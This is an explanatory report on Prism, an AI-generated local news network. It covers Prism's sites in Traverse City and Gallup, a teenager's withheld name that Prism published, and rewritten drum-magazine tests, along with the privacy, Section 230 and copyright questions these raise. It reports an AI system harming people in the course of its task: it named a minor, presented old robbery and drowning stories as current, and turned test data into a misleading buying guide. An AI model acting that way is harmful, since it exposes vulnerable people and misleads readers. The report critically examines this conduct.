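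Prism's badge resembled something readers had asked for. Many participants in Prajod's (2026) *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* suggested a short notice with an icon or link to more detail. The paper illustrates one of these ideas as a brief statement with an "i" button beside it. Prism had the button but not the statement. Prajod warns that long notices that readers routinely scroll past could end up "technically present, practically invisible", and a two-letter badge can fail in the same way. No study has yet tested how often this happens.

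A clearer notice would not have gained every reader's trust. Gallup asked Americans what would increase their trust when a news organisation discloses that it has used AI, and 39% said the use of AI would reduce their trust. Another 22% wanted to be able to check the information against a different source, 20% wanted to know that a human editor had checked it, 11% wanted a human journalist to have reported the facts, and only 7% chose clear disclosure. People seem to have picked one answer each, since the figures add up to 99%, so someone who chose a human editor may well want disclosure too. In Toff and Simon's study, more than 80% of participants said that news organisations should tell their audience when they use AI, and half of those who wanted disclosure favoured bylines that attribute the work to AI.

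No editor had checked Prism's articles, so if an honest label had led readers to trust them a little less, those readers would have been judging them more accurately. Researchers often treat such a loss of trust as a drawback of honest labels, which makes sense for a newspaper whose editors have checked the article.

Labels may have little effect either way. Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* argues that people make snap judgements based on pictures, advertising and familiarity with the brand, and that labels could end up playing only a minor role. Mahadevan told Spin Class that Prism's images and layout were poor, which may have put off some readers who never saw the badge.

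### Does this erode trust in local journalism?

Mahadevan told IPR that low-quality AI stories risk undermining trust in local journalism, historically among the country's most trusted news sources. This is plausible, because if readers take a local name as a sign of credibility and then learn that their local reporter never existed, they may become warier of every outlet with a local name, including the Record-Eagle and IPR.

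Mahadevan's claim that these sites damage other outlets is a prediction that none of the studies above tested. The studies by Toff and Simon and by Prajod and colleagues measured trust in the article or in the outlet that published it. Gallup asked about AI in news reporting, not about local newspapers. Testing the claim would mean showing people an imitation site, telling them what it was, and then asking how much they trusted their own local paper, ideally again some months later.

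Medill Local News Initiative's *As 'pink slime' aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (2023) discusses a Stanford study that found little readership for the earlier, mostly political sites. Philip Napoli, a media researcher at Duke University, cautioned in the article that visits are only the starting point for measuring a site's influence, since its ideas can spread into wider debate. His point applies better to a political talking point than to a profile of a chicken farmer, but the Walmart story shows that a Prism article could also spread well beyond the site.

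Readers who never found out that the reporters were fake had no reason to lose trust in anyone, but they were also the most likely to believe a false story. Clearer labels would have protected them from errors while making them more aware of imitation news, so changes in trust don't fully measure the harm.

### Who answers for the articles

Mahadevan also claimed that a journalist is accountable to the people in a story, while machines that scrape and publish other people's work "are accountable to no one". This is true of both the software and the invented reporters. Jonah Ezell could not have called the reporter named on the article about his farm, and no editor could have disciplined that reporter for a mistake.

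Prism corrected several stories after IPR contacted it, and a publisher can be liable for what its software publishes. David Hoppe, a media and technology lawyer, saw possible claims for invasion of privacy and negligence in Prism's publication of a minor's name, according to Spin Class' *I Try to Assume Stupidity Instead of Malice* (2026). Hoppe was giving a journalist his opinion, not describing a lawsuit, but his view suggests that inventing an author would not remove the publisher's responsibility.

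Most people had very little recourse. Spin Class described it as emailing an anonymous help desk at a four-person start-up, and noted that it is difficult for an American to sue a company based abroad. Someone with a small complaint, like Ezell's about the oversized chicken pen, would be unlikely to hire a lawyer. A local newspaper usually prints its editor's name, and a reader in Traverse City can walk into the Record-Eagle's office and ask for a correction.

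## The name of a minor that reporters had withheld

In the summer of 2026, Prism published a version of an IPR story, written by Prism's system, that included the name of a teenager whom IPR had chosen not to name. The teenager had come to harm in a residential facility, and IPR had interviewed a parent. According to Spin Class, Prism removed the name only after IPR complained, without acknowledgement or explanation.

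The name was correct, so a check for factual errors would not have caught it.

Spin Class learned of the case from IPR, which did not mention it in either of its own articles on Prism. Prism's Daniel Koren did not deny it in the replies Spin Class printed. It is unclear how long the name stayed up or how many people saw it. Koren said that most of Prism's sites had very little traffic, so few people may have seen the name, but readers of local news are the people most likely to know the family.

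### Where the name could have come from

Maxwell Howard of IPR guessed that Prism's system had matched the story to other public sources, such as local government records. Howard said there was no way to know for sure, and Prism declined to explain. The guess is reasonable, because a language model that made up a name would be very unlikely to produce the right one. The name was probably in some source that the system found.

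If Howard is right, Prism named the child because its system used several sources. Koren had cited that same practice to defend Prism against the charge of copying. A program that only reworded IPR's story could not have named the child, because the story left the name out.

Readers can sometimes combine two or more sources to identify a person whom no single source identifies. Suppose a newspaper quotes an unnamed nurse, aged 52, who lives in a certain village and is suing her hospital. The hospital's website lists its nurses, and a running club posts the names, ages and home villages of everyone who finished a race. Neither page mentions the lawsuit, but if only one name fits all the details, a reader who finds both pages can work out who is suing. British journalists call this jigsaw identification.

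The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney gave the best-known demonstration in the 1990s, using hospital data that Massachusetts had released without patients' names but with their birth dates, sexes and postal codes. Sweeney bought the voter roll for the city of Cambridge for $20 and looked for the state's governor, William Weld. Six voters shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his postal code, so Sweeney could pick out his medical record. Sweeney estimated that these three facts could single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%.

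Reporters who protect a source this way leave out the most revealing details, but they have to keep some, or the story becomes too vague to believe. They rely partly on few readers spending an evening searching for a stranger's name. An AI system with a search tool can easily run such searches for every article it writes. It could also have found the teenager's name without looking for it, if a search for background on the story returned a page that contained the name and the model connected the two.

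### Why newsrooms withhold names

The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014) was the current version when Prism published the name. Under the code, journalists should "use heightened sensitivity when dealing with juveniles" and with people who cannot give consent, and should consider how far a publication will spread and how long it will last. A child whose parent agreed to an interview may still have to explain the article to an employer ten years later.

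Another principle in the code fits this case even better, that legal access to information is not an ethical justification for publishing it. If the name was in a public record, IPR could presumably have found it too, and it could have asked the parent regardless. IPR left the name out because readers could understand what happened at the facility without it.

Not every newsroom organisation favours a fixed rule. RTDNA's *Identifying Juveniles*, guidance from an American association of broadcast journalists, warns that strict bans on naming young people can keep the public from understanding important issues, but that a gut decision to name them can do unjustified harm. It gives the most protection to crime victims and children under 13. The guidance therefore leaves some room to name a teenager after careful thought. Nobody at Prism edited individual articles, so it is very unlikely that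 anyone there weighed the decision.

A system told only to add useful context can easily undo a decision like IPR's. In most news stories, adding a missing name makes the article more complete. The finished text does not always show whether a reporter left out a name on purpose or never learned it. Prism has not published its instructions, which may have included a rule about minors that failed. A good language model of 2026 could probably have recognised the problem if instructed to look for one.

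The code is voluntary, so Prism had no legal duty to follow it. The society's members approved a new version in October 2026, with 93% in favour, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). It covers machine-generated content, among other subjects. The draft circulated for comment made journalists responsible for their work whatever tools they use, according to Los Angeles Times' *Journalism’s ethics code gets an AI-era rewrite as trust in media craters* (2026). Under that principle, Prism's owners, not the software, would be answerable for publishing the name.

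Under the 2014 code, journalists should also acknowledge mistakes prominently and explain their corrections. A prominent correction here could send readers looking for the name, but Prism could have written only that an earlier version had identified a minor.

### Koren's answer

Koren's argument that every fix becomes a permanent improvement applies here only if Prism fixed the problem. Prism would not say what, if anything, it had done to avoid publishing another minor's name.

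Comparing each article with its source could have caught a wrong figure. It would also have caught the teenager's name if the system had held any article containing a name that wasn't in the source until a person reviewed it. But this check would also have stopped many harmless articles, since Prism's system was supposed to combine sources. Prism could have limited the check to stories about children, crime or abuse, at the risk of missing some. Even then, someone would have had to review the held articles, and the company had four employees.

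A new rule also does not correct articles already online. Prism had published thousands, and Koren did not say whether anyone had searched them for other names that reporters had withheld. IPR could spot this name because it knew whom it had interviewed.

Howard thought the problem was more basic than accuracy, because AI "doesn't have the heart of a person thinking about how a story is told". He may be right, but people make this mistake too. In the leading Supreme Court case on the subject, a trainee reporter copied a rape victim's name from a police report, and the newspaper printed it against its own policy.

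### Public disclosure of private facts

Because the name was correct, the family could not sue for defamation, which requires a false statement. The more natural claim is public disclosure of private facts, a form of invasion of privacy. In Michigan the plaintiff must show three things, which the state's Court of Appeals set out in *Doe v. Mills* (1995):

- the defendant disclosed private information;
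- the disclosure would be highly offensive to a reasonable person;
- the information was of no legitimate concern to the public.

The disclosure must also reach the general public, not just a few people. Prism's disclosure would probably meet this requirement even if its audience were small. Under the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American common law that judges often follow, publication in a newspaper with a small circulation is enough.

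*Doe v. Mills* looks helpful to the family. Protesters outside an abortion clinic had held up signs naming two women who were due to have abortions there, allegedly after someone found the information in the clinic's rubbish. The court allowed the privacy claim to go ahead because abortion was a matter of public interest but the women's identities were not. A court could similarly find that abuse in residential facilities is a matter of public interest but one teenager's name is not.

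The lawyer David Hoppe told Spin Class that publishing the name fits this claim, "plus a straightforward negligence claim", because no reasonable editorial safeguard had caught it. Hoppe said the key question was where the system got the name. A source "never meant for publication" would seem to increase Prism's risk.

### The Supreme Court's protection for true information

The First Amendment makes such claims hard to win. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a father sued a Georgia television station for naming his 17-year-old daughter, who had died after a rape. A reporter had read her name in the public indictments. The Supreme Court ruled that a state may not punish the accurate publication of a name from open court records. A state that wants to protect someone's privacy has to keep the information out of those records.

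In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper published a rape victim's name that a trainee reporter had copied from a police report. The sheriff's department had left the report in its press room by mistake, and signs there said that rape victims' names were not public. The victim won $100,000 at trial, but the Supreme Court overturned the award. It ruled that a state may punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance only to serve an interest "of the highest order". The Court had already applied this test to a minor's name in *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), although that teenager was a suspect, not a victim.

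If a public court file named the teenager as a victim, Prism would almost certainly win under *Cox*. Michigan's courts have also held that facts in a public record are not private. If an official had released the name by accident, *Florida Star* would still favour Prism, even though nobody meant the name to be published. Hoppe's point about such sources is therefore weaker for government records than it may sound.

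The family's case would be much stronger if the system had worked out the name from records that did not mention the abuse. A child's name is rarely secret, but the fact that this particular child was a victim is private, and no official would have released it. *Cox* would do little to help Prism, which would have to argue that a conclusion drawn from lawful sources is itself lawfully obtained information. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that holds for a machine's inference, and in *Florida Star* it declined to hold that the Constitution always protects true statements.

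Negligence looks less straightforward than Hoppe suggested. The victim in *Florida Star* had sued for negligence, and the Court objected that Florida's rule made the newspaper automatically liable, regardless of whether a reasonable person would find the publication highly offensive. Michigan's privacy claim requires proof of that offensiveness, so it is the safer choice. It also doesn't require a physical injury, whereas under *Daley v. LaCroix* (1970), a person in Michigan can generally recover for negligently caused emotional distress only if it led to a definite physical injury.

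### Section 230

Websites often defend themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects them from liability for what their users post. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, a defendant must show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that someone else provided that information. Prism would have trouble showing the last of these, because its own system wrote the article. Koren's claim that the system wrote each article from scratch may have helped answer the charge of copying, but it would weaken a Section 230 defense.

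In Michigan, federal courts would follow the Sixth Circuit appeals court's decision in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), under which a website loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Unlike Prism's article, the offending statements in that case were written by users, so the gossip site kept its protection even though its operator had chosen which posts to publish and added comments.

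The most relevant ruling on generated text is *Bouck v. Meta*, from a federal court in California in March 2026. Investors sued over fraudulent stock advertisements on Facebook, some of which Meta's AI tool had allegedly helped to write. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the language the tool added was Meta's own creation, even though the fraudsters had supplied the idea. The same day, the judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Law professor Eric Goldman compares the two rulings in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

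Meta also argued in *Bouck* that software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. The judge called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Prism could expect a similar reply if it blamed its automated checks, although Goldman thought the judge had treated the question of what a machine can know too superficially.

*Bouck* is a weak precedent. It was one trial judge's decision at a stage when courts assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and the same judge dismissed the case in June under federal securities law. But other courts have reasoned similarly. In a ruling against LiveRamp, which compiled files on people for sale, the court treated the company as a provider of those files because it was at least partly responsible for creating them (Goldman, *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, 2026). Prism's system would have done something similar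 if it combined a news story with a public record. By July 2026, courts were becoming more reluctant to dismiss generative AI cases under Section 230, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter disagree with *Bouck*. They argue that a generative tool should keep its immunity because its content depends on what the user enters, and the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Even if they are right, Prism could hardly use this argument because, as far as anyone has documented, its own system chose the stories and wrote them without a user's request.

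Prism's better argument would be that the name already existed in someone else's record. Baughman (2026) argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that Section 230 should not protect AI-generated text, but her case is clearest for false statements that originated with a chatbot. Under Goldman's reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 could also protect text that a model repeats word for word from a source. This might help Prism if a public page had already named the teenager as a victim, but not much if Prism's system had made that connection itself, because the harmful part of the article would then be Prism's own work.

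Congress has not settled whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to exclude it, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting, according to Fortune (2025). Under current law, Section 230 would probably not protect Prism. If Prism had posted a link to the article on Facebook, Section 230 would probably still protect Facebook, since Facebook would only have distributed what Prism wrote.

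## The same network in Gallup, New Mexico

Prism had less to rewrite in Gallup, a town of about 20,000 people on the edge of the Navajo Nation, than in Traverse City. Its site for the surrounding county, Prism McKinley County, launched in October 2025, seven months before the company announced the network. By July 2026 it had about 7,400 Facebook followers, more than any other Prism site in New Mexico, as Lohmann reported in *As Gallup officials respond to recent flooding* (2026) for the news site Source New Mexico. (Source New Mexico belongs to States Newsroom, which Agence France-Presse had named in 2024 among the backers of partisan local sites, but its account of Gallup rests mostly on named officials.)

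The town's main newspaper, the Gallup Independent, was still publishing when Prism arrived. It printed its last issue on 31 January 2026, according to Lohmann's *NM news desert grows with closure of longtime Gallup newspaper* (2026). The paper came out four times a week and covered local government, schools, health care and high school sports. Its circulation had fallen from 18,000 in 2006 to just under 5,000. Prism's page ended up with more followers than that, but following a page is free, and some followers may never have read it.

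The weekly Gallup Sun, a monthly magazine and several radio stations remain. The Independent's closure may have made little difference to Prism's system, because the paper was published only in print and a program that searches the web could not have read most of it.

### Old events in the news

In late July 2026, monsoon rains flooded streets and homes in Gallup. Prism published a story about a woman who had drowned in a flood. Matt Robinson, the city's tourism and marketing manager, told Lohmann that the death had happened the year before, and that the story led people to believe the recent floods had killed her. City officials said the July floods caused no deaths or injuries.

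It is unclear whether Prism's article gave the wrong date, no date, or the right date where few people saw it. Howard reported that Prism later cleared its Facebook pages across the country, so the original post is hard to check. Even a correctly dated story could have misled people if a headline about a drowning appeared in their feeds during a flood.

The Walmart story is better documented. On 18 July, Prism reported that two women had been robbed and beaten at the store, one of the main places to buy groceries in Gallup. Later in the article, it gave the date of the attack as 3 March 2020. Police Chief Erin Toadlena-Pablo did not know where Prism had got its information, so Prism's article seems to be the only source for the 2020 date. The Facebook post was widely shared, and the complaints under it about store security suggest readers thought the robbery was recent.

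A simple program could have caught the Walmart story by comparing the dates in each article with the current date and holding back any whose main event was more than a few weeks old. The check would need some judgement, since a 2026 trial over a 2020 robbery is news, but the reports on the Walmart story give no sign of a new development like that.

### A wrong date and a missing name

In May, Prism published a story about a data centre that Teraplex wanted to build in Gallup. It said the city council had deferred action on 29 April. According to Straight Arrow News, the Gallup Sun, which broke the story, had reported that the vote took place a day earlier. *Gallup City Council punts decision on wastewater agreement*, which Bowling and Lohmann reported from the meeting, confirms the Sun's date. The council voted 4–1 on 28 April to delay an agreement under which Teraplex could have bought nearly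 110 million gallons of the city's wastewater a year.

The vote came two hours into an evening meeting, so much of the coverage probably appeared the next day. Prism's system may have mistaken the date of an article for the date of the vote. That did little harm here, but the same mistake could lead it to report a drowning from last year as if it had happened this year.

This was still the best of the Gallup articles that reporters examined. It covered a current and important subject and drew on federal data.

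On 28 July, Prism itself published an article headlined "Gallup officials warn AI news is spreading flood misinformation". It cited Source New Mexico's report and a similar warning from the Gallup Sun, but did not say that the officials were warning about Prism, even though Source New Mexico had named Prism throughout its report.

According to Straight Arrow News, Prism did not appear to know the story was about itself. That is plausible if the model's instructions did not name the publication it was writing for. The instructions could also have told it to keep Prism's name out of articles. Either way, an editor who read the article before publication would have seen the problem at once. The company did not respond to Straight Arrow's questions, and its chief executive, Dekel Valtzer, did not respond to Source New Mexico's.

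### How the city and the police responded

City officials decided to warn the public about Prism during a meeting that was otherwise about the floods and a massive water main break. The police department advised residents on Facebook to rely on "verified sources and/or official government channels". Neither Lohmann nor Straight Arrow reported that anyone was harmed because of a Prism story. The known effects on the city were the fear that Robinson said the stories had caused and the loss of some officials' time in a week when they had little to spare.

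The police department's advice makes sense in a flood, because the city knows which streets are closed and whether anyone has died. It works less well for ordinary news, since residents also need to know what officials would rather not announce. The Independent's publisher, Bob Zollinger, told Lohmann he was proud of a 2010 story about an old booking record that showed an allegation against the then-mayor. The mayor denied the allegation and sued for libel, and the paper won. Zollinger now fears that the council, the school board, the hospital board and the county commission will meet with no reporter present.

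### Where the old stories came from

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, who had been following Prism's sites around the country, thought the McKinley site was unusual because it seemed to base its articles largely on Facebook posts. He told Lohmann that Prism's articles elsewhere were unattributed and sometimes false, but were at least based on the work of news organisations or other credible sources.

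Mahadevan had the advantage of comparing several sites but presented the idea as an impression, and Lohmann's article does not match any Prism story to a particular Facebook post. The police chief's puzzlement over the Walmart story fits the idea fairly well. Facebook posts are also easy to misdate, because when people reshare an old one, the copy carries a new date. But at least two of the known Gallup articles had different sources, namely the federal data and Source New Mexico's report.

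Zachary Metzger of Medill told Straight Arrow News that the cause was a shortage of current news, which leaves such a system with old articles that it cannot recognise as old. Metzger is an expert on the supply of local news, but he was reasoning about how such systems behave and did not describe any test of Prism's. His explanation fits the drowning well but the robbery less well. Prism's article on the robbery included the 2020 date, so the system had the information it needed to recognise the story as old.

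The two explanations are compatible, since an old Facebook post is one kind of old source, but neither fully explains why Prism published the stories. If Prism's software had to produce a certain number of stories a day, it would have used older and weaker material whenever the news ran out. Nobody outside the company knows whether it had such a quota, but the steady output in Grand Traverse County makes one fairly likely.

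A shortage of reporting also weakens Prism's fact-checking. Its "About" page said that articles went through "cross-source fact-checking", according to *Prism News*, a profile by Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. Comparing sources can confirm that a woman drowned, but two reports from last year can agree on that without showing that this year's flood killed nobody. In a town with a daily news website, the system would have had a better chance of finding a current report that contradicted the story.

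The Michigan errors that Interlochen Public Radio listed did not involve old news, but this comparison is rough because it relies on a few articles that critics picked out in each place.

### Was Prism serving news deserts?

Mahadevan inferred from the site's poor sources that McKinley County "must be an actual news desert". Richard Reyes, a former managing editor of the Independent, also used the term in New Mexico News Port's *Gallup feels the loss of its daily paper*. Metzger, however, said he would not consider the county a news desert, and pointed to the Gallup Sun and two public radio stations, KSHI in Zuni Pueblo and KTDB in Pine Hill.

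Metzger is right by Medill's definition, but that definition depends on whether outlets exist rather than how much they report. One analysis found that KSHI got 95% of its revenue from federal funding, and Congress has since cancelled $1.1 billion for public broadcasting. KGLP, a public station in Gallup whose board Reyes chairs, has not done much local news either. "I don't think we've served our listeners the best", said Raymond Calderon, another board member. Nationally, local coverage looks worse when measured by the number of journalists instead of outlets. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) reports that 70% of counties are severely undercovered.

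Big stories in Gallup still get covered. The Gallup Sun and Source New Mexico both reported on the data centre in the spring, and Navajo Times' *Gallup data center water deal draws Navajo concerns* (2026) followed in June. The coverage the town has lost is mostly routine, and many people in such places make do with social media. In a Medill survey listed in Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2026* (2026), roughly half of people in news deserts relied on sources other than news organisations. If Mahadevan is right, Prism's system also relied on social media and republished the town's own Facebook posts as news articles, which made them look more reliable than they were.

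Prism's claim is even weaker for the network as a whole. In its launch announcement, Prism Media said its local sites covered "places mainstream outlets stopped writing about years ago". Media Bias Fact Check's 28 July list of all 84 counties includes small rural ones such as Owsley County in Kentucky, but also San Francisco, Miami-Dade and the city of Baltimore, which the press has clearly not abandoned.

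Eight of Prism's 84 sites are in New Mexico. A report by the New Mexico Local News Fund found that nearly half of the state's local outlets are in four metropolitan areas: Albuquerque and Rio Rancho, Santa Fe, Las Cruces, and Farmington. Prism had sites for the counties that contain all of those cities except Las Cruces, so four of its eight New Mexico sites were in the places that already had the most news.

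Metzger noticed that several of the 84 counties had lost a newspaper fairly recently, and suspected that this had attracted the company. That may be true elsewhere, but Prism arrived in Gallup about three months before the city lost a newspaper.

Because Prism depends on other outlets' reporting, it has the least to offer in places with little local news. It had plenty of material in Traverse City, but residents could already read the originals. People in Gallup needed another news source more, and Prism gave them a story about a robbery from 2020. Spin Class quoted Allan Leibowitz, an Australian journalist whose articles Prism also rewrote, as saying that AI "can't discover something that isn't already on the web."

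### What AI could do with public records

Local governments already put many of their records online, however, and this is the best argument for a project like Prism's. According to a second press release, carried by Inter Press Service as *Prism Launches AI-Native Publishing Platform Operating More Than 200 Niche Publications Nationwide*, a rural county of 30,000 people "generates no advertising revenue worth chasing". That reasonably explains why such places lose their papers. If software can write articles for almost nothing, a very small audience might be enough to pay for them. The saving is mainly on writing, though, and much of the cost of local news is in finding things out. Software can reduce that cost too when a public body posts its agendas, minutes and recordings online.

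On the day of Gallup's vote, the city council in Birmingham, Alabama, also put off a decision about data centres. Citizen Portal's *Birmingham council delays vote on data-center zoning after hourslong hearing* (2026) is an AI summary of that meeting. The accompanying notice says that AI wrote the article and makes mistakes, refers readers to the full meeting video, and provides a link for reporting errors. A program that starts from a recording is less likely to get the date of the vote wrong, and a reader who doubts the summary can watch the meeting. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Midcoast Villager, a weekly in Maine, has partnered with a start-up developing a tool to summarise public meetings, and that the local news company Patch is working on its own.

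Meeting summaries can be wrong too. The Journal reported in *Montezuma County warns residents of AI-generated misinformation* that the Colorado county had warned residents about misinformation in AI-generated summaries of its commissioners' meetings. A recording also leaves out what happens outside the meeting. Bowling and Lohmann spoke to protesters before the Gallup meeting, and afterwards Teraplex's co-founder told them the company had been having "informal conversations" with city officials for several months. Residents would probably want to know that, but a program summarising the video could have reported it only if someone had mentioned it during the meeting.

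Metzger thinks AI can help local journalists with early research and large sets of data. *Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that AI is more likely to benefit a community if the work begins with that community's needs. KGLP could try this approach. It wants to do more local news, perhaps starting with short updates and meeting summaries, and Reyes and Calderon hope to involve student journalists from the University of New Mexico's Gallup campus. Software could draft the summaries, and a student could check them against the recording and call a councillor about anything unclear. There is no sign that Prism, which had its head office in Tel Aviv, had anyone in Gallup to make such checks.

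## A drum magazine's rewritten articles and what copyright protects

Prism's hobby sites rewrote other people's work too. In the summer of 2026, Prism's Daniel Koren emailed Allan Leibowitz, who has run the Australian electronic percussion magazine digitalDrummer since 2010. Koren linked to a Prism article about the magazine's product tests, which was a rewrite of one of Leibowitz's own articles, and asked him to share it with his readers.

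Leibowitz then compared the two sites and found that Prism had published articles matching eight of the ten stories digitalDrummer ran between 10 June and 15 July 2026, according to Spin Class. Some were product announcements, which Prism's system could have written from the manufacturers' press releases. Others were interviews, contributed articles and tests that had originated with digitalDrummer. IPR made no such count for Traverse City, so this is the best available measure of how much of one outlet's work Prism reused.

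### How a latency test became a buying guide

Electronic drums have a short delay, called latency, between a drummer hitting a pad and the sound coming out. It depends largely on the module, the box that turns hits into sound. Manufacturers generally don't publish latency figures, but digitalDrummer has measured them for well over a decade.

The original article explained why these figures need context. Leibowitz wrote in digitalDrummer's *When AI Becomes the Expert* that Prism's version kept the figures, reproduced one of the magazine's graphics and cited digitalDrummer as the source, but turned the explanation into a buying guide. The guide named the fastest and slowest modules from an outdated version of the results table and drew conclusions that Leibowitz had not reached. A reader who used it to choose a module could easily have bought the wrong one.

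Koren said that Prism's system chose whichever angle would be most useful to readers. A ranking is more useful to a shopper than an essay on testing methods, provided the ranking is right. Checking the figures against their source might not have helped, because they did come from digitalDrummer. If nobody else was publishing such tests, there was also no second source to check them against.

Leibowitz uses AI himself for research, transcription and illustrations. He worried that another site could publish rival articles almost at once and compete for the same readers and advertising without paying for any of the work. He asked for the article to come down, but it is unclear whether Prism removed it. He has less protection under American copyright law than he might expect.

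### Facts are free

Copyright protects original writing, pictures and other creative work from the moment someone records it, but it does not protect the facts in that work. The leading case is *Feist v. Rural* (1991), in which Feist, a publisher of telephone directories, copied 1,309 listings from a small Kansas phone company, including four fictitious ones the company had planted to catch copiers. The Supreme Court ruled for Feist because names and numbers are facts, alphabetical order is too obvious to count as creative, and the effort of collecting listings does not earn copyright protection.

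Leibowitz's latency figures took years of testing, but they are also facts, like the details the chicken farmer Jonah Ezell gave UpNorthLive about his business, so anyone may repeat them. This rule seems unfair to whoever did the work, but local journalism depends on it. If the first outlet to report a recall petition owned that news, no other outlet in Traverse City could follow up the story.

A collection of facts can have some protection if the author selected or arranged them in an original way, but that would not help Leibowitz much. A table that lists every module tested, from fastest to slowest, has little originality, much like a phone book. A table of only the modules the editor thought worth buying would be more original, because choosing them involves judgement.

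### Wording and structure

To win a copyright case over text, a publisher has to show that the defendant copied it and that the two versions are substantially similar in the parts that copyright protects. Reworded text can still infringe. The defendant in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999) sold short English versions of Japanese business news articles. The appeals court in New York found that most of them infringed because they followed the Japanese articles closely, often sentence by sentence and in the same order. But a version that arranges the same facts differently, with different sentences and phrasing, does not infringe.

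Two New York judges have applied this test to AI summaries of news and reached different results. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over summaries from ChatGPT and Copilot. Stein found that the summaries differed from the articles in style, length and sentence structure, and that many were bullet points or short paragraphs, according to *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026).

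That November Judge Colleen McMahon let a similar claim go ahead against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The publishers, including Politico and the Los Angeles Times, had supplied 75 examples of its model's output and said 50 contained word-for-word copying. One allegedly repeated eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very minor changes, according to McMahon's *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2025). McMahon decided only that the publishers had alleged enough to continue, not that Cohere had infringed. The two rulings also conflict less than they appear to, because Cohere's output was often much closer to the originals.

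If Prism publishes new articles of the kind Koren described, they would be fairly safe from copyright claims, but lightly altered ones of the kind IPR described might not be. Ezell saw the article about his farm as a short summary of the facts, and such a summary is hard to challenge under copyright law.

The latency article is a difficult case for Leibowitz because the changes he objected to most, the new emphasis and conclusions, made Prism's version less similar to his and therefore easier to defend. Copyright does not require a rewrite to be accurate or to credit its source, and giving credit does not excuse copying.

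News organisations suing AI companies face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*, experts say the organisations have to show that chatbots use their prose and not just their facts, or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism.

### Photographs

Copyright law protects photographers much better. A photograph of a farm shows facts, but its framing, light and timing are usually original enough for copyright, and Prism could not reproduce the picture without copying them. Crediting UpNorthLive in a caption would not have given Prism permission to use the farm pictures from UpNorthLive's report.

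Any copyright claim over a picture depends on who owned it. If a station employee photographed the farm, the station probably holds the copyright. If Ezell supplied the pictures, the copyright probably belongs to whoever took them, and UpNorthLive may have no claim. Prism might have argued that it had permission to use Traverse Connect's portrait of the deputy city manager, because organisations often give the press such pictures to use.

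The graphic Prism took from digitalDrummer is harder to classify. Its design may have been original, but a plain bar chart contains little beyond the data.

An AI illustration can also infringe copyright if the software starts from a photograph and keeps too much of it. Prism's pictures of local people probably didn't infringe in this way, since some of them showed the person as the wrong race.

### Fair use

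A publisher that has copied protected material can still escape liability if the copying was a fair use, which courts decide by weighing four factors together. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so this defence matters only for Prism's photographs and any articles that followed the originals too closely.

| Factor | A closely rewritten article | A news photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Against Prism: same purpose, and commercial | Against Prism: it illustrated the same story |
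| Nature of the original | For Prism: published and factual | Mixed: published, but more creative |
| Amount used | Depends on how close the wording was | Against Prism: the whole picture |
| Effect on the original's market | Probably against Prism | Against Prism: it avoided a licence fee |

The first factor favours a transformative use, meaning one with a new purpose or character. The law names news reporting as an example of what can be fair, and Koren could have pointed to the context that Prism added. But the Supreme Court held in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) that a new style or message is not enough by itself. Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and the Warhol Foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine, a market that the photograph also served. An article about a Traverse City farmer for readers in Traverse City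 has the same purpose as the report it came from.

Diab defends AI summaries more convincingly by arguing that they change how people search, since readers can compare sources and ask further questions. This argument fits chatbots well, but Prism's articles were ordinary web pages. Diab also cites a report in which the US Copyright Office considers AI systems less likely to be transformative when they produce shortened versions of news articles instead of links.

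On the fourth factor, Prism could have argued that it did little damage. Most of its sites had very few readers, according to Koren, and readers in Traverse City could read many of the originals for free. A court would also ask what would happen if many companies did the same. If ten networks each rewrote every UpNorthLive story, the station could lose a lot of advertising even if none of the ten had a large audience.

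A system that extracts facts from an article usually has to copy its text first, and that copying may also infringe copyright, even though readers would never see it. According to Diab, American courts have consistently held that such intermediate copying can be fair use if the final product does not substantially reproduce protected material. A September 2026 ruling gave publishers a better response to that argument.

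### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions. Anyone may copy the decisions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to build a competing search tool, and Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw's content to it, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

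Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor, LegalEase. Each memo contained a legal question that LegalEase had written using the headnotes, along with four to six relevant court decisions. Ross trained its AI on the memos, and its users never saw the headnotes.

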